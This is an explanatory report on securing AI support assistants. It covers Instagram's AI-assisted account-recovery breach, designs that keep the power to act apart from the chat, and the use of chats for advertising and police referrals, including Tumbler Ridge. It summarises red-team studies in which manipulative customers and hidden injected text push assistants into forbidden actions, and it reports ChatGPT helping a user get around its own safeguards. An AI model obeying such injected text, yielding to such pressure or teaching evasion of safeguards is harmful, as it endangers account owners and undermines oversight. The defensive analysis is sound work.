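Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. It kept using AI for support. "We agreed to leave all products on," according to its internal documents, apart from one experiment called IG Forgot Password Chat. This is consistent with the letter's statement that Meta had disabled the tool if the experiment was the part of the system that attackers had used. Europa Press contrasts Meta's response with that of Salesloft, a software company that took its Drift chatbot completely offline after a 2025 breach affected more than 700 organisations.

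Meta's argument for keeping the rest was that its automated support agents had helped increase the number of people recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% in 2025. That increase benefits people in the same position as the victims of this breach. But Meta gave no starting number, so nobody outside the company can compare how many accounts its AI helped recover with how many it helped attackers steal.

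Meta notified the attorneys general of California and Vermont, as well as those of Maine and Nebraska. Its formal notices to users are dated 19 June, almost three weeks after the discovery, although Instagram had sent many people security warnings earlier. According to the Maine form, Meta did not offer victims identity theft protection.

The same month, ClassActionU, a site that recruits plaintiffs, invited victims to join a possible class action, which may be hard to win. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge dismissed an earlier case about hacked Facebook accounts because the plaintiffs had not identified any promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken. He let them try again. Instagram's users would have one advantage over those plaintiffs, because Meta's own lawyer admitted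 in a letter that the system did not properly verify the email address.

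## How can the power to act be kept apart from the conversation?

When someone asks a support assistant to reset a password, the model only produces a request, and something else has to decide whether the platform carries it out. On Instagram, that decision depended on an email check outside the model, and the check failed. Platforms can arrange the decision in at least five ways, from weakest to strongest: write the rules into the assistant's prompt, give the assistant fewer tools, put an authorisation service between the model and its tools, limit the assistant to filing requests for another system or a person to decide, or give it no connection to accounts.

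### The program that overwrote the bills

Programmers met this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file where it should save debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer entered the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

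Hardy traces the problem to the compiler serving "two masters", not to its code, which was correct until Tymshare added the permission. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and didn't have one.

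A support assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. The person in the chat names an account, and the platform gives the assistant the power to reset its password. If the software behind the tool checks only whether the assistant may reset passwords, every request will pass. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish what the agent may do there or for whom.

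NIST's *SP 800-53 Revision 5.1*, a catalogue of security controls for organisations, requires least privilege in entry AC-6, which means that each user, and each program acting for a user, gets only the access its task needs. One of the sub-entries describes almost exactly Hardy's problem, in which people who use a program with higher privileges than their own may indirectly gain those privileges. Entry AC-5 requires separation of duties, which means that organisations must identify which duties need different people and then set up access to match. Neither entry is among the changes that NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) lists for the latest release, in August 2025.

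Least privilege limits the damage a thief can do by fooling a chat assistant, and separation of duties means the thief must also get past another person or system.

### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest safeguard is a sentence in the assistant's standing instructions, such as "never send a reset link to an address that is not on the account". An engineer can add it in a minute, but the model then has to apply it correctly in every conversation, including those where people try to persuade it to break the rule.

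Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested this kind of instruction on three language models from different families. The prompt required explicit approval before any dangerous operation. Each model judged 150 proposed operations, five times each, and together they let through 78.1% of the dangerous ones. One model let through every dangerous operation because it treated the words "please execute this" as approval. The other two sometimes demanded confirmation for harmless deletions. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, even though Jing had turned off the setting that adds randomness. Jing concludes that a prompt can request compliance but cannot enforce it.

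Jing's cases were commands to a computer's operating system, so the percentages may be quite different in a support chat. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a platform's situation. It simulates a shop whose support assistant has 33 tools and a written policy. Another AI plays a customer who wants something the policy explicitly forbids, such as a gift card sent to an outside email address without prior approval. The customer can't see the policy but changes tactics whenever the assistant refuses, perhaps by pleading urgency, claiming that a previous agent agreed, or threatening to go to a manager.

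The assistant fails if it uses a forbidden tool or if the shop's database ends up in the wrong state. The second condition matters because the customer ends with a legitimate request, which an assistant that has become too suspicious may also refuse. Averaged over six models, the failure rate was 17.5% higher with these attacks than with four earlier attack methods. It rose by a further 17% when the customer began with an innocent, unrelated request, a trick that human fraudsters also use. The two defences that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried reduced failures by only 8% to 9% on average.

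A prompt can still tell the assistant which evidence to ask for and how to explain a refusal, and a good one will prevent many pointless requests. But an instruction in the prompt shouldn't be the only thing protecting somebody's account from a stranger.

### A shorter list of tools

If the assistant has no tool for suspending accounts, nobody can persuade it to suspend one. But the developer has to remove the power from the software that carries out the model's requests, not only from the list of tools the model receives.

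*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, the most restrictive of which is the action-selector pattern. The model chooses from a fixed list of actions, and the result goes to the customer without passing back through the model. The paper's example is a customer service chatbot that can do three things: link to the customer's last order, send the customer to the settings page to change a password, or send them there to change payment details. A thief who completely fools this chatbot gets a link to a settings page and still can't log in. The design is safe partly because it doesn't attempt account recovery, so it can't help an owner who has lost her password.

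Tool restrictions have done well in tests. Progent, a 2025 system that applies fixed least-privilege rules to an agent's tool requests, cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard prompt-injection test, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another test, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) applies Hardy's capabilities to AI agents. It describes an agent running in a sealed compartment of seL4, an operating-system kernel. The compartment holds a capability for each function the agent may call. The security has to come from leaving out capabilities the task doesn't need, because moving the agent into the compartment did not in itself make it more secure.

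These tests mostly concern hidden instructions in material that an agent reads. This is a real danger for a platform's assistant. Suppose a user asks it to look at an abusive post and report it, and the post contains white text on a white background telling the assistant to unblock the abuser. Several of the patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe would help:

- In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of steps before it reads any outside text. Here the steps would be to read the post and file a report. The hidden text can't add an unblocking step, although it might still distort the wording of the report.
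- The dual-model pattern gives the post to a quarantined model that has no tools. A privileged model has the tools but never sees the post. The quarantined model might return one of a few permitted labels, such as "harassment", or a sealed value that ordinary software inserts later.
- In code-then-execute, the model writes a short program that calls the tools and hands outside text only to models without tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) turned this pattern into a working system called CaMeL.

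*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested such a split against 649 attacks that had all worked against a single agent with full access. When one agent read the untrusted material and a different agent held the tools, only two attacks (0.31%) succeeded. Keeping full access but forcing messages into a rigid data format let 14.18% through. Using both the split and the rigid format stopped every attack. The attacks were chosen because they had worked against the older design, so attackers who knew about the split might have done better.

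None of this would have done much to protect the owners of the stolen Instagram accounts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that plan-then-execute doesn't protect against instructions in the user's own message, and in account recovery the user may be the attacker. If a thief asks the assistant to link a new address and send a reset link there, the assistant plans both steps and carries them out as planned.

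Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick way to notice this. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Account recovery through a chat needs all three, because anyone can open the chat and claim to be locked out. Meta published the rule five months before it launched its support assistant, for which the email check was supposed to be the reliable validation.

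### An authorisation service

An authorisation service is ordinary software, outside the model, that decides whether a particular user may have the action she has requested. Imagine that the suspended user from earlier has her account back and asks the assistant to change her email address. The process might go like this:

1. Her login attaches an account number to the session, and the model has no way to alter it.
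2. The model emits a request to change the email address and fills in the new one.
3. The software adds the account number from the session. If the model has written a different number into the request, the software ignores it.
4. The authorisation service compares the user, the action and the account with its rules. If no rule permits the change, it refuses.
5. The software makes the change, or it sends the refusal back to the model, which explains it to her.

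How much should the service permit? Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more rights than the user it is serving, and preferably fewer. Millstone (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, adds a ceiling. Whoever owns the data sets the maximum access, and the rules for a particular agent can narrow this but never widen it. For a platform, the two ideas combine into:

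assistant's permissions = what this user may do ∩ what the platform allows through chat

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. For example, a user can be allowed to delete her own account, but a platform might decide that nobody should be able to do so through the chat.

The checks are fast. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) turned the written policies of simulated customer service desks into rules that software could apply, and its system made about 24,000 authorisation decisions a second. A model usually takes far longer to write a sentence than this system took to make a decision. When agents tried to break a rule, the system improved compliance without lowering the share of tasks they completed.

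Writing the rules takes more effort. *LEANGUARD* (2026) needed 45 rules, in 583 lines of code, to cover 43 tools across a simulated shop, airline and phone company. An AI drafted the rules and people corrected them. That isn't much code for three businesses, though a real platform would have many more tools and exceptions. The rules also cover only the part of each policy that software can enforce when the agent uses a tool. An authorisation service can block a refund, but it can't stop the assistant from promising one, which was the problem at Air Canada.

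Another gap is that a service can approve every lookup correctly and still let a patient questioner learn more than any single lookup reveals. In Millstone's tests, the system kept protected values from the agent, but four of the agent's final answers contained an exact value it had worked out from other data. In a separate trial, the number of rows left after filtering revealed something about the hidden rows.

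Account recovery is the hardest case for an authorisation service because the user can't log in. Step 1 in the list above fails, and the session has no trustworthy account number. The service needs other evidence of ownership, such as control of an email address that has been on the account for a while, a phone the owner has used before, or an identity document. If the platform has none of these, better software won't supply them, and the platform has to choose between turning away some genuine owners and letting in some thieves.

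The service must also check every request, including those that arrive by unusual routes. An engineer who reads the design can easily believe that a check runs when it doesn't. Jing found four faults in the system he built, all by running attacks against it rather than reviewing the design. Someone could probably have found Meta's fault just as easily by asking the assistant to send a link for a test account to an unrelated address and checking whether it arrived.

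### Requests that somebody else decides

Even a good authorisation service relies on rules written in advance, and some decisions don't fit rules well. For example, judging whether a suspended user's screenshot was misleading requires looking at the screenshot itself. In such cases, a platform can limit the assistant to filing a request and have another system or a person make the decision.

In Jing's system, a planner, which can be a language model, drafts an action, and a policy gate approves or rejects it. An executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor regularly reviews the log. On a 313-case benchmark, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent could act directly and 7.7% of the time with the full system. But much of the improvement came from a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a command can reach even if the gate has approved it. Without the sandbox,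 30.8% of attacks succeeded. A platform could get a similar benefit by running its password tool with credentials that don't work on the enforcement database, which would limit the damage from a mistaken approval.

The system also refused about one in nine harmless tasks (11.1%). This is an annoyance for an engineer, but a support assistant that refused one in nine honest users would leave many of them locked out of accounts they depend on, and the platform would need staff to handle their cases.

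Two of the faults Jing found would also matter on a platform. In an early version, an attacker could get approval for one action and then swap in another before the executor ran it. In account recovery, an attacker could get a reviewer to approve sending a link to the owner's old address and then change the address. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to use the same approval twice. Jing fixed these faults by tying each approval to the exact content of the action and making it expire after one use. The system then blocked 100% of attempts to reuse an approval.

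Logs need testing too. In Jing's tests, the log silently lost about 10% of its entries when two programs wrote to it at once and 31% when eight did. A large platform has far more than eight programs writing at once. NIST's catalogue includes controls for logging every use of a privileged function, barring the people who manage access from also managing the audits, and telling users at their next login about changes to their account's security settings. A reliable log that somebody read might have exposed the Instagram attacks much sooner.

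Having a person make the decision mainly takes time and attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and Meta cites blind confirmation as one way a design can follow its Rule of Two and still fail. A reviewer who sees 300 requests in a day, nearly all of them honest, will probably start approving them by habit. If the assistant summarizes the user's case for the reviewer, a user who has persuaded the assistant may also persuade the reviewer through the summary. A form that shows the original post, the rule at issue and the account's history, all taken directly from the platform's records, gives the reviewer a chance to reach a different conclusion.

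### When the second party is another AI

Paying people to approve requests is expensive, so platforms will be tempted to use another language model instead. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a design in which a second model reads the conversation and checks each request that would change something. If it blocks a request, it returns an explanation that can help the assistant fix the problem. Unlike fixed rules, a model can judge whether a customer agreed to a cancellation fee halfway through a long chat. But the checker reads the same conversation as the assistant, so a misleading story could fool both. In the tests on simulated shops and phone companies, the same model, GPT 5.4, also did both jobs.

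A copy of the model might make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of over 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

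Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second, after allowing for other differences. Sharing an architecture added nearly 8 points on the second. One Llama model and its version that can also process images gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues also had models mark each other's work. Each tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

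These questions tested knowledge rather than resistance to fraud, so the 60% doesn't measure how often a checker would miss an attack. But if two models tend to choose the same wrong answers in an exam, they would probably also fall for some of the same frauds.

Here is an invented example of what this could cost. A platform receives 100,000 account recovery requests, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The assistant rejects 900 of the frauds, but the other 100 fool it. The number of stolen accounts is then:

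thefts = 100 × share of those 100 that the checker misses

Suppose the platform can choose from three checkers: an independent one that misses 5% of the frauds that fooled the assistant, a model similar to the assistant that misses 60%, and a fixed rule that misses none but sends 5% of honest users to manual review.

| Checker | Stolen accounts | Honest users sent to manual review |
|---|---|---|
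| No checker | 100 | 0 |
| Independent checker | 5 | 0 |
| Similar model | 60 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 4,950 |

The independent checker and the similar model would both sometimes block an honest user, but the table leaves this out for simplicity.

The similar model might look almost as good as the independent checker in a test. Suppose the platform tried both on all 1,000 frauds. The independent checker would miss 50, or 5%. The similar model might miss only 60, or 6%, all of which also fool the assistant. A manager comparing 5% with 6% could reasonably choose the cheaper similar model and end up with twelve times as many stolen accounts. The platform needs to test a checker on the attacks that get past the assistant, because the checker makes no difference to the rest.

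The fixed rule prevents every theft in the table, but 4,950 honest people have to wait. Reviewing their cases at ten minutes each takes 825 hours. The rule's safety also depends on the manual review, because thieves may be able to request it too. If all 100 do, the reviewers face 5,050 cases, about 2% of them fraudulent. If one thief in ten gets past the reviewers, the platform loses 10 accounts, twice as many as with the independent checker.

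Buying the checking model from a different company would help somewhat, but probably less than expected. Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models make similar mistakes even when they come from different companies and have different architectures, and a platform would presumably want an accurate checker. Giving the checker different information seems more promising. If a program checks only the age of the email address, the device and recent changes to the account, a false story told in the chat can't mislead it.

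### No connection

A platform can also give the assistant no access to accounts, records or enforcement. The assistant then answers from public help pages and tells users where to go for anything else. Nobody can use it to steal an account, however easily the model can be manipulated, and the platform doesn't have to write or test authorisation rules for it. This is a sensible choice for a small company that can't afford to do either properly.

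Keeping the power to act out of the chat protects less than it seems to, though. Taking the chat out of account recovery removes a fast way for locked-out owners to get back in, and it doesn't repair a broken check that a web form also relies on. The assistant can still give a wrong deadline for an appeal, since a model needs no tools to say something false.

### Which separation each action needs

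A platform can choose a different design for each action the assistant takes. The same chat can explain a rule without connecting to any other system and pass an appeal to a person a minute later. The choice should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, whether the platform could undo it, and whether the person harmed would be the one in the conversation. A user who files a silly appeal through the chat mostly wastes a reviewer's time, but getting another user suspended harms someone who may not know the conversation took place.

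| Action | Separation | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a rule | No connection. The assistant uses public help pages, and staff write the text for deadlines and penalties. | Nothing changes on any account. The main risk is a wrong explanation, which access controls can't prevent. |
| File an appeal | An authorisation service lets the user appeal only decisions about her own account, once each. A suspended user needs a login that works for appeals and nothing else. | A mistaken appeal costs a few minutes of review. The limits stop people from flooding the queue or appealing in someone else's name. |
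| Reset a password | An authorisation service applies a fixed rule, and the link goes only to an address that was on the account well before the request. Other cases go to manual review, and the platform alerts every address on file. | A thief can do lasting damage within minutes. The assistant can't tell an owner from a thief by what they type, so its opinion shouldn't count. |
| Lift a suspension | The assistant files a request. A person or an independent system decides, using the original post and the account's record and not the assistant's summary. | The user has a strong motive to persuade the assistant, and a wrong decision could bring back a scammer. The decision often needs judgement that a fixed rule can't supply. |
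| Suspend another user | No connection to the power to suspend. The assistant may pass on a report, which gets the same treatment as one from the ordinary report button. | The target isn't in the conversation and can't answer. If reports through the chat carried extra weight, groups of users could use it to silence people. |

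## What data should pass between the assistant and the other systems?

An assistant that can't change anything on an account can still reveal who reported a post, and a conversation with it can lead to an advertisement, a ban or a visit from the police. Enforcement records passed to the assistant mostly concern the person who is asking, and giving it a narrow view of them is useful and fairly safe. Passing chats to the other systems means using what a person wrote for one purpose for a different one. The case for this is weak for advertising and everyday rule-breaking, and much stronger for threats to somebody's life.

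### What the assistant should know about a case

The user whose corrected screenshot led to a suspension wants to know what she did wrong. To answer her, the assistant needs her account status, which rule the platform applied to which post, the stage of her appeal, and any labels that limit who sees her posts. Without these, it can only describe the rules in general, and she might delete the wrong post or miss the appeal deadline. The platform already has all of this information, and EU law requires the platform to give her much of it.

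But spammers would ask the same questions. Suppose a platform labels any account that posts the same reply too many times in a day, and a spammer knows only that the limit is between 1 and 1,024. If the assistant reports new labels immediately, the spammer can try 512 replies from one account, then 256 or 768 from another depending on the result, and find the exact limit in about ten tries. A page of labels like X's would allow the same trick, though a chat makes follow-up questions easier. The platform can make this harder by updating labels slowly and withholding numerical limits and scores from the assistant. An honest user rarely needs these numbers. It helps her to learn that the platform objected to her screenshot, but not that a model scored it 0.93.

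Enforcement records can also expose the people who report posts, even with their names deleted. If a user shares a post with four relatives and the assistant mentions that a report came in on Sunday evening, she may well work out who sent it. It is safer not to tell the assistant whether anyone reported the post. The user loses little, because the platform should have removed the post for breaking a rule, not because somebody complained.

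Attackers can also use reports for prompt injection. Report forms often have a comment box, and what a stranger types there may end up in the account's file. If the assistant reads the file, the comment could include an instruction to send the account's owner to a fake login page. Hidden text in a post or on a web page could make the assistant leak the owner's record, for example by adding it to the address of a link.

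A read-only view of the user's own record avoids most of these problems. Ordinary software takes the account number from her login, fills in a short form from the platform's records and passes the form to the assistant, which can't search for anything else. The form might be divided like this:

| The assistant receives | The assistant does not receive |
|---|---|
| The status of her account and the end date of any restriction | The status of anyone else's account |
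| A link to the post, and the rule the platform applied | The detector's score, or the limit that triggered it |
| The stage of her appeal and the deadline | Reviewers' names and notes |
| Labels and demotions, with the date of the last update | Whether anyone reported her, who they were or what they wrote |

Every field on the left is a date, a link or a choice from a fixed list, so a stranger has nowhere to write instructions. An attacker who completely fools the assistant gets only the record of the account they are logged in to. If that account is stolen, the thief can usually already read the owner's private messages, which are more valuable than the record.

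The form has to be complete, or the assistant will wrongly reassure people, as an assistant relying on X's incomplete labels would. The model could also misread a complete form. Displaying the form in the chat beside the model's explanation would let the user check the explanation against it with almost no effort.

Sometimes the platform has a good reason to give the user no details. If it is helping the police investigate a group that trades child abuse images, for example, an accurate answer from the assistant would warn the suspects. In such cases the software should leave the fields empty and supply a fixed sentence written by staff, because the model might otherwise invent an explanation.

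### Chats that shape feeds and advertisements

The largest known flow from an assistant to other systems is Meta's use of AI chats to personalise feeds and advertisements. Meta announced on 1 October 2025 that this would start on 16 December (PPC Land, 2025). At the time, more than a billion people were using Meta AI every month. Meta compares a chat about hiking to a like on a page about hiking.

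A chat usually contains much more personal information than a like, though. Liking a hiking page shows an interest in hiking, but someone who asks an assistant for an easy trail may explain that she is recovering from surgery or that her husband has just left.

Meta promises not to base advertisements on what people tell its AI about their health, politics, religion or philosophy, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, or trade union membership. Meta's announcement includes no similar promise about posts and reels. Software also has to read a conversation to tell whether it concerns health, and many conversations are hard to classify. For example, a question about trails suitable for a wheelchair is about both hiking and health.

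*Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025) reports that users can't opt out of this use of their conversations. They can adjust their advertising preferences, stop using Meta AI, or keep an account out of Accounts Center, where people link their Meta accounts. If someone hasn't added WhatsApp there, Meta won't use their WhatsApp conversations with its AI to personalise Facebook or Instagram.

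The change initially applied in "most regions", and Meta said it hoped to extend it everywhere. Particle News' *Meta to Use Meta AI Chat Conversations to Personalize Feeds and Ads*, a news summary, lists the European Union among the places left out at first. It adds that the change covers only conversations from 16 December onwards and does not affect encrypted messages.

A message can reach Meta if its recipient shows it to the assistant. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compares versions of Facebook's privacy policy and finds that the new one covers prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback. It also covers what other people tell the AI about a user, including messages the user sent them. So if a man pastes his sister's message into Meta AI and asks whether she sounds angry, Meta may collect her words even if she has never used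 the assistant.

Meta's best argument is that advertising pays for a free assistant, and an ad for boots doesn't harm a hiker. But a platform could give users much of the benefit by asking permission. People on Threads already change their feeds by writing a request, and an assistant could put a button under its answer for anyone who wants to see more about trails. Far fewer people would probably press it than Meta can reach by default, which may explain Meta's choice.

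Conversations with a support assistant deserve stricter treatment than other chats. Someone who has just explained that a thief emptied her account is an ideal target for a fake recovery service, and she contacted support because she had no choice. Meta made its announcement five months before its support assistant launched, so it is unclear whether the announcement covers support chats.

### Rule-breaking in a chat

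Platforms could also search chats for violations of their rules. This makes sense when the misuse happens in the conversation itself, as when someone uses the assistant to write scam messages. It makes much less sense for spam or harassment on the platform, because the platform can already see the posts. Reading private conversations would add little evidence, and some of it would be misleading. A user who asks how to word a joke so that the filter won't remove it may be planning to evade the rules, or may have already had three harmless jokes removed.

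An appeal is a bad place to look for violations. Our suspended user, trying to be helpful, might tell the support assistant that she has been reading her friends' posts from a second account. If the platform then bans that account too, she loses it because she answered honestly. A platform could avoid this by using what people write in an appeal only to decide the appeal, with an exception for threats to life. Purpose limitation, the data protection rule against reusing data for an incompatible purpose, also supports this restriction.

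Threats of violence are different because they may appear only in the chat. Most of what outsiders know about using chats to refer people to the police comes from OpenAI. Its assistant, ChatGPT, isn't attached to a social network, but a platform that wanted to refer its own users would face the same decisions.

### How a chat reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how the company checks conversations and accounts for violations. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, using tools including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When these systems flag a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer with limited access to the user's information reads the exchange in context and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer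 can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for closer review.

If OpenAI decides the offence deserves a ban, it disables the account, may ban the same person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria for the level of risk, and notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

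According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had earlier said that it trained ChatGPT to steer users who discussed self-harm towards help, while human reviewers could report people who threatened others.

The ban and the referral are separate decisions, and OpenAI can make one without the other. In June 2025 it did exactly that.

### Tumbler Ridge

That month, Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in British Columbia, spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Decoder. Company leaders decided the case didn't meet the threshold of "credible and imminent" risk (Mother Jones, 2026), and OpenAI banned the account without telling the police.

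Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, admitted that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI discovered it only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, despite having a system meant to catch banned users who return. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the original account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company had loosened its criteria, so a user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time before OpenAI would consider a referral. OpenAI promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on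 the thresholds in its automated systems.

Some of these changes were already under way before the shooting, since the letter dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago". If the looser criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence. The letter doesn't mention any such review. A platform that changes its referral rules should review the old cases it narrowly decided not to refer, which should be few enough to make this practical.

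Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors later added 30 more, according to a press article that the law firm Edelson republished.

The province itself sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says the lawsuit alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation comes from whistleblowers who spoke to the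 Wall Street Journal, and no court has ruled on it.

Most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats with ChatGPT are still secret. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to hand them over. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that by 30 October the company had gone to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents. An American journalist obtained some of the conversations, and Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that they show ChatGPT teaching the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. Keeping enforcement records away from an assistant would not prevent this, because a model can give useful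 advice on evasion without seeing any record.

### Privacy for the novelist and the killer

Tumbler Ridge is the hardest case for anyone who wants to keep assistant conversations separate from enforcement. People tell an assistant things they wouldn't tell anyone they know. Separation protects a novelist researching a massacre and a teenager with a revenge fantasy he will never act on, but it also protects someone planning a murder. The platform can't make an exception for that person alone, because it would have to scan everyone's conversations to find his.

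The case is better evidence for changing the referral threshold than for scanning more conversations. OpenAI had no wall, its software picked out the right account, and people read the conversations and argued about them. The failure came afterwards, when the company decided what to do with information it already had. Supporters of scanning can still fairly say that a wall would have prevented even the ban.

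It also shows that a ban without a referral can be a poor compromise. The user learned from the ban that OpenAI had noticed her, but the company didn't alert anyone who could have visited her home or taken away a gun. She carried on with another account that OpenAI didn't connect to her. Nobody knows whether a warning to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting the following February, because that depends on what they would have found and done.

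The lawsuits give companies a reason to refer many more people. A company that fails to report a killer may face dozens of claims, while an innocent person visited by the police may never learn that a chat was the cause. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a referral that led to a man's detention in Brazil. The 36-year-old farmer was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

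His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, that is a bad way to transfer data. A user who writes "Yes, with the knife" could be answering a question about the plot of a crime novel or about his own plans. Without the replies, it is harder to find out whether the referral saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail.

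### Scanning a billion chats

People who intend serious violence are extremely rare among the users of a popular assistant, so even an accurate scan will mostly flag innocent people. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show the effect, and they don't describe any real system:

- The platform scans 1 billion chats.
- One chat in a million comes from someone who really intends serious violence, which makes 1,000 chats.
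- The software flags 90% of those.
- It also flags 0.1% of all the other chats by mistake.
- Each flagged chat belongs to a different user.

The results are:

dangerous users flagged = 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

innocent users flagged = 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

The software correctly clears 99.9% of innocent chats, yet it flags about 1,100 innocent users for every dangerous one. This count is somewhat too high because it assumes that each flagged chat comes from a different user, and a single crime writer might account for ten. If the flagged innocent users had two flagged chats each on average, the scan would flag 500,000 of them.

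The false alarm rate matters far more here than the share of dangerous users the software catches:

| Innocent chats flagged by mistake | Innocent users flagged | Dangerous users flagged | Share of flagged users who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000,000 | 900 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 900 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 900 | 8% |

Even in the last row, which would require an exceptionally good detector, eleven out of twelve flagged users are innocent. A platform that automatically suspended flagged accounts, or sent every flag to the police, would do far more harm than good.

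Human review can improve these figures a lot. In the second row, if reviewers cleared 99.9% of the innocent users and kept 80% of the dangerous ones, the police would receive about 1,720 names, of which 720 (42%) would belong to dangerous users. If the reviewers cleared only 99% of the innocent users, the police would receive 10,720 names, and just 7% would belong to dangerous users. At five minutes per chat, the review would take more than 83,000 hours, which is a week of full-time work for about 2,100 people.

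OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users must have had well over a billion chats in that time, so the real process refers far fewer people than the one in this example. Either chats by people who intend violence are much rarer than one in a million, or OpenAI's detectors and reviewers miss many of them, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

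Searching for known child abuse images produces far fewer false alarms than predicting violence, because matching a file against a list requires no guess about what a person intends. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. A platform could reasonably scan for such images everywhere and still be very cautious about predicting violence.

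### Testing the compromises

Most compromise proposals combine a high threshold for referral, human review, separate storage, short retention and a published count of referrals. OpenAI already had the first two in June 2025, so Tumbler Ridge is a partial test of these proposals.

A threshold for referring users to the police can be based on how serious the feared harm is, or on how likely and imminent it is. The feared harm in this case was a fatal shooting, so a rule limited to threats to life would not have ruled out a referral, but the case fell short on credibility and imminence. A platform can therefore stay strict about severity, and never report anyone for drugs or insults, while accepting weaker evidence about dates and methods when lives are at stake. This would produce more false alarms. In the example above, if reviewers cleared 99.8% of innocent users instead of 99.9%, another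 1,000 innocent people would be referred to the police.

Human review is essential at these error rates, but it requires enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. A platform with too few reviewers would do better to flag fewer chats and read each one properly. Review also means that strangers read private conversations, nearly all of them innocent, and this is a real loss of privacy even when nothing else happens.

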